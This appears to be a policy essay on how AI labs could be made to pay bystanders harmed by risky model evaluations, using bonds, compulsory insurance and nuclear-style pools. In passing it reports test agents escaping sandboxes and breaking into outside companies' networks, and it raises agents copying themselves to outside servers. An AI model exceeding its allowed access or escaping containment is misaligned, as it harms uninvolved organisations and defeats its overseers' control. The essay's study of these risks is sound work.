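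The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a full evaluation agreement, *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*. It was written for chatbots that do tasks such as planning meals, not for agents that break into networks. Neither NIST nor the company supplying the chatbot indemnifies the other. The liability clause refers to the Anti-Deficiency Act and the Federal Tort Claims Act, the second of which lets people sue the US government for some of its employees' negligence.

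A bystander could have trouble claiming under the Federal Tort Claims Act after an evaluation accident. The Act generally excludes mistakes by independent contractors, and NIST planned to have contractors build and manage the system through which people would use the chatbots. The Act also protects some policy judgements, and the government might argue that allowing internet access during a test was such a judgement.

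### Safe harbours and copyright indemnities

A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action over their tests. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls for one because AI companies' terms of service often restrict safety research, and companies sometimes suspend researchers who report flaws. A lab could promise not to sue or ban someone who tests its model in good faith. That promise would not pay for the payroll company's losses, and the lab cannot waive the company's claims. If legislators created a safe harbour, they would need to preserve bystanders' claims explicitly, or a careless evaluator might use the safe harbour as a defence against them.

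AI companies also offer their customers indemnities for copyright claims. National Law Review recommends that customers ask for cover against claims that a service, model or output infringes other people's rights, including claims about training data. An evaluator with only that protection would be covered if a publisher sued over the model's text, but probably not if the model broke into the payroll company.

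## Should labs post a bond or prove cover before risky tests?

A bystander with a valid claim can collect only if the lab or its evaluator has the money. American launch companies and coal-mine operators must show in advance that money will be available, and a government could require the same of labs before they test a dangerous agent with its safeguards off. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) offers an argument for this. It compares the 2026 accidents to a chemical leak that drifts over a town whose residents never signed a contract with the plant. Insurance can protect the plant's finances, Mogull writes, but governments regulate chemical plants because of the harm they can do outside the fence.

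### How a bond differs from insurance

An insurer sets its premium to cover the claims it expects to pay. A surety expects the lab to reimburse it for any payment to a victim, so its fee mostly reflects the risk that the lab can't. The surety may also ask a financially weak lab for cash as security.

Suppose a lab pays a fee of 1% a year, or $2 million, for a $200 million bond. Its agent causes the payroll company a $20 million loss, and the lab is fully liable. The table compares the bond with an insurance policy that has a $1 million retention and a limit well above $20 million. It leaves out the fee and the premium, and assumes that a bankrupt lab has nothing left for its creditors.

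| Arrangement | Lab bears | Surety or insurer bears | Payroll company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, solvent lab | $20 million | nothing | nothing |
| Bond, bankrupt lab | nothing | $20 million | nothing |
| Insurance, solvent lab | $1 million | $19 million | nothing |
| Insurance, bankrupt lab | nothing | $19 million | $1 million |

The solvent lab with a bond pays $22 million that year, including the fee. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point saves this lab $200,000 on average. It saves the insured lab only $10,000, plus any reduction in its premium.

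But a surety that expects a rich lab to repay it has little reason to inspect the lab's test machines. A careless lab with plenty of money could pay a lower fee than a careful start-up. The bond preserves the lab's own incentive to be careful, but it doesn't add an inspector with money at stake.

A bond can also pay when the lab acted deliberately. Insurers exclude harm the policyholder intended, partly to stop people from insuring against the consequences of their own wrongdoing. A bond mostly avoids this problem because the lab has to repay the surety.

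An ordinary bond guarantees only what the lab owes. If a court rejects the payroll company's claim because its loss was purely financial, the surety pays nothing. But a law that requires the bond can also specify what the lab owes, such as a bystander's reasonable costs of investigating a break-in.

### Space launch: proof before lift-off

US commercial space launch is the closest working model. A company cannot launch until it has shown the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it can pay for a certain amount of damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) traces this system to a 1988 law, passed partly because treaties make the United States liable when an American launch damages another country.

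The FAA calculates that amount, the maximum probable loss, for each licence. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, define it as the greatest loss reasonably expected from the launch. Losses from harm to outsiders count if their probability is at least one in ten million, and losses involving government property and personnel count if it is at least one in 100,000. The FAA has 90 days to produce the figures once it has the company's data.

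The FAA simulates how the launch could fail, including where debris would land and how many people it would hit. According to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee's report to the FAA, each casualty counts as $3 million, a value that hasn't changed since 1986, so 30 casualties would count as $90 million. Casualties determine about 80% of the third-party requirements for the flight itself.

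The company must then cover the calculated loss, up to $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government property. Both caps fall if the world insurance market can't supply that much at a reasonable cost. Responsibility for outsiders' claims has three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The launch company's insurer, or the company from money it has set aside | The maximum probable loss, up to $500 million |
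| Second | The US government, if Congress provides the money | Up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars |
| Third | The launch company | Everything above that |

The first layer was affordable when GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the system in *Commercial Space Launches* (2012). The required cover averaged $99 million and ranged from $23 million to $267 million. It cost about 1% of the amount insured, so the average launch company paid around $1 million. SpaceX needed the full $500 million for the ninth flight of its Starship rocket, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*.

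The company must send the FAA proof of insurance at least 30 days before the launch, or 60 days if it uses another method. The rules also remove some of the usual reasons for an insurer not to pay. The policy must pay from the first dollar unless the company has set aside money for a deductible, and it must stay in force even if the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay the premium. The insurer may still refuse to cover a party that broke the policy's conditions. A rule for AI evaluations should remove that exception for claims by bystanders.

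The launch company, its customers and their contractors also sign waivers, agreeing to bear their own losses from property damage and injuries to their employees, whoever was at fault. Outsiders don't sign, so they can still sue. The required insurance covers all the participants against outsiders' claims, and the insurer generally can't recover its payment from any participant.

That would solve the problem of an evaluator having only $3 million, because the lab's policy would pay the evaluator's share of the $20 million. But, as with a full indemnity, the evaluator would have little financial reason to be careful.

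### How well has the launch system worked?

Claims from third parties have hardly tested the launch insurance system. The FAA committee counted about 1,000 US launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public, and the claims that did arise were a small fraction of the required cover. GAO found in 2012 that no claim anywhere in the world had ever reached the layer a government would pay. This record shows that launch companies can buy the cover and keep growing, but it is much weaker evidence on whether victims of a large accident would get their money.

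The second layer, government payment for liability above the required cover, might take a long time to arrive. The launch statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, gives the President 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan after a court finds that liability may exceed that cover. Congress must then approve any money it has not already provided. The government won't pay for a launch company's wilful misconduct, and the layer applies only to licence applications received by 30 September 2028. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) describes criticism that the government's support is unpredictable because Congress must fund it.

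Proof of cover doesn't remove a victim's need to sue, either. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the owners of 53 homes in south Texas had sued SpaceX, alleging damage from the noise and sonic booms of Starship tests. Although SpaceX had to show that it could pay such claims, the owners still have to prove that the tests damaged their homes.

The FAA chose the one-in-ten-million threshold so that launch companies would still need liability insurance. In 1996 it calculated that a launch from a federal site had no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of injuring an outsider. A threshold of one in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero and required no insurance, which the FAA thought Congress could not have wanted, so it made the threshold ten times stricter. The committee wants to return to one in a million, arguing that newer calculations would still produce a maximum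 probable loss above zero. Its members came from the aerospace industry, which would benefit from lower requirements, but they are right that the FAA chose the threshold to get the result it needed.

A government that copied these rules for AI would have to change the definition of harm. The launch rules cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property. A company that spent $20 million investigating stolen files and warning its customers would probably get nothing under that definition.

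The calculation would also be much harder for an AI test than for a rocket launch. The FAA knows where a rocket is going, how much it weighs and who lives underneath. One of Anthropic's models attacked a company because of the company's name, and no one could have used a map to identify that company in advance.

### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

Launch companies can already use money in escrow (held by a third party) or their own reserves instead of insurance, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page. The committee wants the FAA to accept surety bonds, bank letters of credit and parent-company guarantees as readily as insurance. It notes that hazardous waste rules allow these, as well as tests in which a company simply shows that it has enough money. Coal mining shows the danger of relying on such a test.

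Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start a surface mine. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company abandons the mine, and the regulator releases it in stages as the land is restored. But the law lets regulators accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, if the company passes a financial test.

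In May 2015, after coal prices fell, Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified for its $411 million in self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without replacing them, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Arch Coal went bankrupt the following January with about $486 million in Wyoming self-bonds, and the state accepted a priority claim of $75 million. Peabody, the largest American coal company, filed for bankruptcy in April.

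Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they came out of bankruptcy, so taxpayers avoided the worst outcome. But for months before that, Wyoming had relied on the failing companies' own promises to protect it if they failed. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office suggested that Congress end self-bonding.

A frontier lab could pass almost any financial test today, but a disastrous accident could destroy investors' confidence in it just as the claims arrived. A regulator should therefore accept a lab's own money only if the lab puts it in a separate account that its other creditors can't reach.

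Ordinary surety bonds can also fail together. When the coal company ERP Environmental Fund collapsed in 2020, West Virginia's regulators feared that calling all its bonds could bankrupt the surety that had issued about $115 million of them. Bonds for frontier labs would have the same weakness if one surety guaranteed several labs that used the same evaluator.

Coal mining is an easier case in one respect, because a regulator can measure the mine and estimate the cost of filling it in, and everyone knows the work will be necessary. Most AI evaluations harm nobody, and the cost of a harmful one is hard to predict.

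### Making agents put up a stake

Some blockchain systems require participants to deposit money that they lose if they break the rules. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, adapt this idea to AI agents that trade and do jobs for people online. They doubt that every agent could put up its own deposit, or that one central body could judge every kind of task. In their proposal, an insurer deposits a stake on the agent's behalf in return for a premium and access to the agent's private records. The agent may also deposit a smaller sum, which works like a retention.

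A user who suffers a loss files a claim with the insurer. If the insurer refuses, the user can put down an additional deposit, which the insurer must match, and an independent verifier decides who is right. The loser forfeits its deposit and pays the verifier's fee. A user who wins gets compensation from the insurer's stake.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, under three conditions:

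- The insurer's stake is at least as large as the user's loss, *L*.
- The agent's deposit plus the value of its future business is greater than what it gains by misbehaving.
- 2*L* + *B* is greater than *F*, where *B* is the deposit in a dispute and *F* is the verifier's fee.

The third condition is meant to ensure that users pursue valid claims. It counts the user's loss twice, because the proof treats compensation as profit without subtracting the loss it replaces. Given the proof's other assumptions, the correct condition is *L* + *B* > *F*, which should still hold for any loss worth disputing.

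A more important assumption is that the user notices the loss and the verifier never makes a mistake. If only one in five harmful acts came to light, the deposit and future business together would have to be worth more than five times the gain from misbehaving. The proposal also doesn't let bystanders claim, only the user who gave the agent its task. And an agent in an evaluation doesn't earn money by breaking into the wrong company. The lab saves money by skipping a precaution, so it should put up the stake.

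Hu and Chen present the mechanism as a pattern for others to develop. They list several unsolved problems, including insurers colluding with agents and many agents failing at once. Two of the mechanism's features would be useful in an evaluation bond. The guarantor can see the agent's records, and a refused claim goes quickly to someone independent.

### A possible rule for evaluations

A lab should have to post a bond before it turns off the safeguards that protect ordinary users and runs an agent that has shown it can break into realistic computer systems. This should apply even if the lab believes the machines are offline, because that belief proved wrong at Anthropic. The requirement should also cover training runs of the same kind.

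A lab could post one annual bond to cover all its tests. The FAA can approve launches licence by licence, but nobody could approve 141,006 evaluation runs one by one.

To set the amount, a regulator could estimate how many organisations a single failure might affect and what each would lose. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Planning for 40 victims at $5 million each, close to IBM's estimate for the average data breach, gives $200 million. The regulator could then adjust the bond for how well the lab contains its tests, as in this example with invented amounts:

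| Riskiest tests the lab runs | Bond | Annual fee at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| On a sealed network that an independent auditor has checked | $50 million | $500,000 |
| With a limited connection, or no audit | $200 million | $2 million |
| With open internet access | $500 million | $5 million |

A lab that sealed its network and passed the audit would save $1.5 million a year compared with the middle row. A surety that looked only at the lab's finances would not offer that saving.

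A public agency should hold the bond and be able to use it to compensate any organisation whose systems an agent entered without consent. The organisation would have to show that the agent came from one of the lab's tests and what the intrusion cost, but wouldn't have to prove negligence. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker at first, so the lab should have to hand over transcripts and network records within, say, seven days of a credible claim. If the lab refused, the agency would presume that the lab's agent was responsible.

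The bond should cover the full cost of investigation, repair and notification, and lost income up to a cap. These are the costs that negligence law and the launch rules are most likely to leave out.

Payment has to be quick because a bystander needs investigators within days. The lab could have 14 days to pay the first $500,000 of documented costs and 60 days to pay the rest. If it missed a deadline, the surety would have to pay within ten days. An independent assessor would settle disputes over the larger sum. If the assessor later found that the agent hadn't caused the loss, the claimant would have to return the money.

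Claims should remain possible for at least two years after a test. Launch cover can normally end about 30 days after an orbital launch because people notice falling debris quickly. Harm from an AI test can take longer to discover, as when Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion.

### What if nobody knows the worst case?

A launch-style probability threshold wouldn't work for AI agents. None of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review caused a catastrophe. Even if those runs were independent and typical of future tests, the results would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was below about one in 47,000 per run. Showing that it was below one in ten million would take roughly 30 million runs without a catastrophe, all with models as capable as the next one to be tested.

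The $200 million is enough for ten accidents like the payroll company's, or for one that spreads to 40 organisations. It isn't an estimate of the worst case, and the regulator should say so. The lab would remain liable for anything larger, but guaranteeing payment for a catastrophe would take other arrangements, such as an industry-wide pool like the one that covers American nuclear plants. The regulator should recalculate the amount whenever a much more capable model enters testing.

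### What if the lab is too rich to care?

A $2 million fee or a $20 million loss is negligible for a company worth over a trillion dollars. A bond would deter a rich lab little more than ordinary liability already does. Most of the added financial pressure would come from the wider duty to pay, which covers losses for which courts might not otherwise award damages.

Losing time would matter more. The FAA can suspend the licence of a launch company that breaks the financial rules. An AI regulator could likewise require a lab to stop similar tests after a serious accident until the lab had restored the bond and an auditor had confirmed that it had fixed the cause. Such an audit might have delayed OpenAI's return to cybersecurity testing in July, which came a day before its agents escaped again. The pause should be short and limited to tests with the same weakness, because a long one could hold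 up useful safety work.

### What if a small evaluator can't get a bond?

No surety would issue a $200 million bond to an evaluator with $3 million, because the evaluator could never repay the surety for a full claim. Small launch companies face a milder version of this problem. According to the FAA committee, insurance takes up a larger share of their costs per mission than it does for larger companies, and brokers have seen the FAA impose large insurance requirements on small rockets.

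The lab whose model is under test should provide the bond, and the bond should also cover the evaluator's share of the liability, as rocket launch insurance covers contractors. This would usually be fair, since the lab trained the model and agreed to switch off its safeguards. When a government body such as AISI runs the test, the government could guarantee payment instead. An independent researcher who tests a released model with its normal safeguards on wouldn't need a bond.

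The evaluator should still have some of its own money at risk. It could deposit $250,000 in escrow and forfeit the money if its carelessness caused the accident. Even a stake that small would make it worth spending an hour checking the internet connection.

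## Who could cover a catastrophic loss?

Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a cloud service and causes 2,000 of the service's customers, including the payroll company, to lose $10 million each. The total loss is $20 billion. If OpenAI's reported policy of up to $300 million applied, it would pay at most 1.5% of that, and a $200 million bond would pay another 1%. A very rich lab might be able to pay the rest, but a smaller one would go bankrupt and leave most of the loss with the victims.

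The accident would also strain the victims' own insurers. If every victim had a cyber policy like the payroll company's, with a $5 million limit, cyber insurers would owe $10 billion, more than three times what the NotPetya malware cost insurers worldwide.

### How one failure reaches many policies

This is accumulation risk, and in the cloud example it arises even if none of the victims uses AI. Businesses' own use of AI adds to it, because over 80% of the models they build on come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trout and colleagues give a mild example of a shared fault. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A comparable flaw in agents that move money could be expensive.

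Accumulation has other sources too. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A weakness in one communication protocol may affect most agents. One appeal court ruling can make thousands of policyholders liable for something they weren't liable for before, and such shifts helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents from different companies could also trigger one another's mistakes, as automated trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

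The 80% figure overstates the danger somewhat, because most application developers keep a backup model from a second supplier. It also matters less for evaluations, because an unreleased model isn't in anyone's product. An accident during its testing could cause widespread losses only by reaching something that many businesses share, such as the cloud service. The exception is a test that exposes a fault in a model already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was.

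Insurers currently control accumulation by excluding large failures at model suppliers and keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars. This makes sense for them because nobody can tell them how likely an event like the cloud accident is, but the exclusions leave the loss with whoever suffers it.

### How American nuclear plants share the cost

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which added a $500 million government guarantee and capped the industry's liability at the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system works for large reactors today:

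1. The plant's owner must buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site.
2. If the public's losses exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can add 5%.
3. The industry's liability ends there, at about $16.3 billion per accident.
4. Congress decides whether victims get more. The act doesn't say where that money would come from.

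A $20 billion accident would therefore use up $500 million of insurance and $15.8 billion from reactor owners, leaving $3.7 billion for Congress to consider.

Victims' claims are also easier to prove. After a severe release of radiation, they must prove only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radioactive material caused it, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). They don't have to show that anyone was at fault.

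The system worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the insurers later settled a class action for economic loss. The total came to about $71 million, including legal costs. But no American accident has ever used up a site's own insurance, so the shared payments are untested. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. An AI version would need a lender to pay victims in the meantime.

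### Do shared payments make companies police one another?

An owner of ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has good reason to care how other companies run theirs. A careless owner has a weaker incentive to prevent accidents at its own plant. While the shared payments are covering the damage, a careless owner with one reactor pays about one cent of each extra dollar, and the other owners pay the rest. The scheme therefore depends on the other owners being able to inspect the plant and put pressure on its managers.

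American reactor owners can do both, through an industry body that rates plants and through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own) that covers damage to the plants themselves. But the shared payments probably don't explain this, because Congress introduced them in 1975 and the industry founded its ratings body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The stronger motive may have been fear that another accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which AI labs already share.

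### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that its liability cap spares reactor owners the extra premium they would pay for full cover against the worst accidents. This saving is a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

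Estimates of the subsidy's size differ greatly. The Congressional Budget Office, writing when the cap was about $10 billion, thought the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant, or a few million dollars per reactor each year. Grist cites a much higher estimate from the federal Energy Information Administration, roughly $30 million per reactor each year in 1991 dollars. If accidents above the cap exceeded it by an average of $100 billion, that estimate would imply one such accident about every 33 years across 100 reactors. The US has had none since 1957, which makes the lower estimate more plausible but doesn't prove it.

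In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. A lab would then have to pay for a catastrophe even if an outside evaluator had left the connection open.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, opposes copying Price-Anderson for AI. He argues that society can reasonably relieve a nuclear plant's owner of liability for the most extreme losses because regulators know how to make the plant safe. Since nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, he argues, labs need every incentive to find out.

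Weil has the better argument on the cap, particularly now that some labs are so rich. Suppose a lab that could pay $200 billion runs tests with a 1% chance of causing that much damage. Halving the chance would save society $1 billion on average, so it would be worth spending $500 million to do it. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, the lab would save only about $80 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. Trout replies that a high cap does little harm because companies stop adding precautions beyond some level of damage. That may be true of a lab that would be bankrupt anyway, but it isn't true of a lab that could pay for the whole loss.

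The original reason for the cap also doesn't apply to AI. Congress wanted to persuade companies to enter the nuclear industry, whereas technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI without a cap. Insurers don't need a cap either, since their policies already limit their losses. Congress could require insurance and shared payments and leave the lab liable for any remaining losses.

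### Trout's compulsory policy

Trout contrasts two ways of making catastrophe cover compulsory.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier labs |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and similar disasters |
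| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would underprice policies to win customers, learn the real price only as claims came in, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest labs would insure themselves through pure captives, which cover only their parent companies.

The narrow version would force somebody to study the worst accidents. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a lab a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. A site with one nuclear reactor pays about 0.2%. Trout expects the market to offer nothing above $500 million, so he suggests that governments encourage labs to form a mutual insurer. If the labs refused, governments could make insurers cover them together through a joint underwriting association, which pools risks that no insurer wants to take alone.

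Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surplus premiums to the labs and could borrow their engineers. But a mutual with five members resembles a captive. Trout and colleagues expect it to be independent enough of any single lab to act as a check. It would be less independent of the five together, which might agree on a lenient standard. A joint underwriting association would charge more, but insurers with their own money at stake would set the standard.

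Two billion dollars is about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value in November, so the policy would hardly change how large a loss a lab of that size can afford. It would pay only a tenth of the $20 billion cloud loss. Its main benefit would be to give an insurer enough money at risk to hire engineers and inspect the tests.

### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe lab from a dangerous one. Trout answers that a government agency would have the same difficulty, and that an insurer can make cover conditional on precautions even when it can't price them. He also examines how insurers have handled four other kinds of catastrophe.

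In cyber insurance, even the worst-hit insurers of large and complex risks rarely paid out more than about 130% of their premiums in claims, and they usually recovered within two years. But Trout acknowledges that their policies had extensive exclusions and low sublimits for catastrophes. The record shows that these insurers could price the risks they agreed to cover, but the narrow mandate would make them cover much of what they had excluded or capped.

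Covid-19 showed that exclusions can fail. Many insurers that covered businesses for lost income thought they had excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that they hadn't. The problem was worse with terrorism, which American insurers commonly included in commercial policies at no extra charge before 11 September 2001. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which many excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. The price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

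Nuclear insurance is Trout's most encouraging case. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming roughly one serious reactor accident per 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums normally include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been more cautious than well informed, but they did charge for a risk that the government's study had greatly underestimated.

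After 2026, every insurer knows that an agent can escape from a test. But insurers do badly with dangers they have overlooked, and they may not have considered how an escape could cause a $20 billion loss. Trout would therefore require them to search regularly for new threats.

### Would insurers weaken the law or replace the regulator?

An insurer can reduce its claims by making accidents rarer or by lobbying for laws that make victims' lawsuits harder to win. Trout responds to the worry about lobbying by noting that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

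That evidence comes from markets with many insurers, but Trout's proposal would probably create a monopoly. He acknowledges elsewhere that a monopoly insurer could hold down claims by keeping the industry's standards low, because negligence cases depend so much on industry custom. It might even decline to fund safety research that would raise those standards. The mandate would be risky without strict liability, which largely removes this motive by making the insurer pay however common the bad practice was.

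Some critics also fear that governments would leave safety to the insurer and never develop their own expertise. Trout points out that private and public rules can support each other, as when insurers helped develop airbags and then lobbied to make them compulsory. Nuclear power is better evidence, since the NRC and the insurers' pool have both inspected plants for decades. Governments could also tell an AI insurer how a model scored in classified tests of its ability to help build weapons, an ability no private inspector could measure. But governments can only do this if they run such tests, so a mandate shouldn't weaken bodies such as AISI.

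### Are there enough labs to form a pool?

The nuclear industry could replace the government's guarantee only once it had 80 large reactors. Each reactor's operator owed up to $5 million per accident, so when the 80th reactor received its licence in 1982, the combined commitment reached $400 million. Together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, this matched the $560 million of protection that Congress had set in 1957.

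Five labs could raise $400 million much more easily, at $80 million each. Matching today's $15.8 billion would take about $3.2 billion each, which the richest labs could afford but a smaller one might not. The number of members matters more if one fails. The nuclear pool would lose about 1% of its money if the owner of one reactor went bankrupt, but the AI pool would lose a fifth if a lab did, and that lab would probably be the one that caused the accident.

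A small pool also can't count on losses averaging out from year to year. If each of five labs had a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss, premiums equal to the expected losses would total $500 million a year. The pool would pay nothing in about 95% of years, but a single loss would equal 20 years of premiums. American Nuclear Insurers faces a similar problem and, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, spreads the risk of a few reactors across many insurance companies. A pool of only a handful of labs can therefore work if outside insurers supply much of the money.

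Keeping the labs' losses independent would be harder. Four of them had accidents in exercises from the same supplier, and one serious accident could make it harder for all of them to raise money. Insurers' investments would lose value too, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. An AI pool should therefore collect a good part of its money in advance instead of relying on promises to pay later.

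Rivalry between labs is another obstacle. Most utilities served separate regions when they began inspecting one another's reactors, so they could share safety records without losing customers. A lab that let a competitor's engineers read its test transcripts might reveal details of its next product. The pool would need its own inspectors, who would have to keep each lab's secrets from the others.

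### Bonds from investors or a promise from the government

A catastrophe bond would solve the problem of collecting money after a disaster, because investors put the full amount, say $500 million, into a trust at the start. A crash in AI shares couldn't stop the payment if the trust held only safe assets.

This security is expensive. Paying investors five percentage points above a safe return on the $500 million would cost $25 million a year, and covering a $20 billion loss would take 40 such bonds. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The contract must also define the disaster precisely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and investors who stood to lose $500 million would have a strong incentive to contest the definition.

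A government can promise far more without setting money aside. Many countries combine public and private money to cover nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. After the September 11 attacks, the US government agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses, which brought insurers back to the market. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard.

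A government could limit moral hazard by charging a risk-based fee for its guarantee. The fees that reactor owners paid for the old federal guarantee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running it more safely didn't lower them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests basing an AI developer's fee on regular surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. Respondents would estimate the chance of specified disasters and predict what others would say, and the government would pay more for answers that proved more common than predicted. In theory, respondents would then earn the most by being honest, as long as most of the others were honest too.

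But honest experts can still be wrong, and no one can check their survey answers against disasters that haven't happened. If they all wrongly believed that a lab's test machines were offline, as Anthropic did, the fee would be too low. Trout also recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, so a lab might save little by testing the finished model more safely. A government that guaranteed evaluations should base at least part of the fee on inspections.

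A government guarantee suits the part of a loss that is too large for insurers and bonds, provided the government can recover what it pays from the lab if the lab survives. Otherwise the guarantee would in effect cap the lab's liability.

### What if nobody is left to compensate?

Some experts fear that a future AI system could kill most or all of humanity. No insurance policy could compensate for that, and Trout notes that governments could not pay the damages either. A fee charged before a dangerous test could still discourage a lab from running it, because the lab would pay whether or not the disaster happened.

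Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when an AI system causes a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The victims would split that amount as punitive damages, so each would get $20 million on top of the $100,000. Developers would then have to consider the risk of catastrophe even though no court could make them pay for one afterwards.

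The award in this example is too small to do that fully. The developers pay only if a smaller accident happens and somebody sues. If the chance of that is one in ten, they expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. An award of $20 billion would correct for this, but it could bankrupt the company and bring back the problem Weil is trying to solve.

Trout raises other objections. Judges have traditionally reserved punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and very large multiples of the actual loss may be unconstitutional. Juries' estimates of the risk would also vary widely. If the payroll company sued over a $10 million break-in, one jury might estimate a one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe and add $10 million, while another might estimate one in 1,000 and add $1 billion. A lab facing such unpredictable awards might spend its money on lawyers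 instead of safety.

Weil accepts that the estimate is difficult, but every policy on catastrophic risk needs one, and a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also wants compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous abilities, so that labs pay something before an accident. Legislators would have to reconcile compulsory insurance with punitive damages, because California and some other states don't let insurers cover punitive damages. If a court dismissed the payroll company's claim because the loss was purely financial, it couldn't award punitive damages either.

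Weil's approach works only if smaller accidents tend to come before large ones. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that labs might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a lab might train its agents to leave small companies alone without making them any less likely to copy themselves to outside servers. He would therefore set the highest awards for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. If a test could cause a catastrophe with no smaller accident first, a government would have to set the safety conditions itself and forbid the test until the lab met them.

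## Would these costs make labs test less or disclose less?

A lab may run too few tests if it has to pay for the harm they do but earns little from the protection they give everyone else. It may also prefer not to find out what went wrong in the tests it does run.

### A useful test that nobody runs

Suppose a test is worth $30 million to society, after the cost of running it. The lab gets $4 million of that, mostly from an earlier release. The public gets the other $26 million, because the test reveals a weakness that the lab can fix before criminals exploit it. The expected harm to bystanders is $1 million, but the insurer has few past claims to judge by and charges $5 million for cover. Society would gain $29 million from the test, or $25 million if the insurer spent the extra $4 million on paperwork. The lab would lose $1 million, so it drops the test.

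| What the lab pays for | Cost to the lab | Lab's gain from the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | $4 million | Runs it |
| The expected harm | $1 million | $3 million | Runs it |
| The expected harm and a $2 million bond fee | $3 million | $1 million | Runs it |
| Insurance | $5 million | –$1 million | Drops it |

The third row overstates the bond's cost per test, since one annual fee would cover all the lab's tests. Even so, only insurance stops the test, because it costs five times the harm it covers. A rich lab with a choice would run the test without insurance. The objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory insurance in a market with few sellers than against liability itself.

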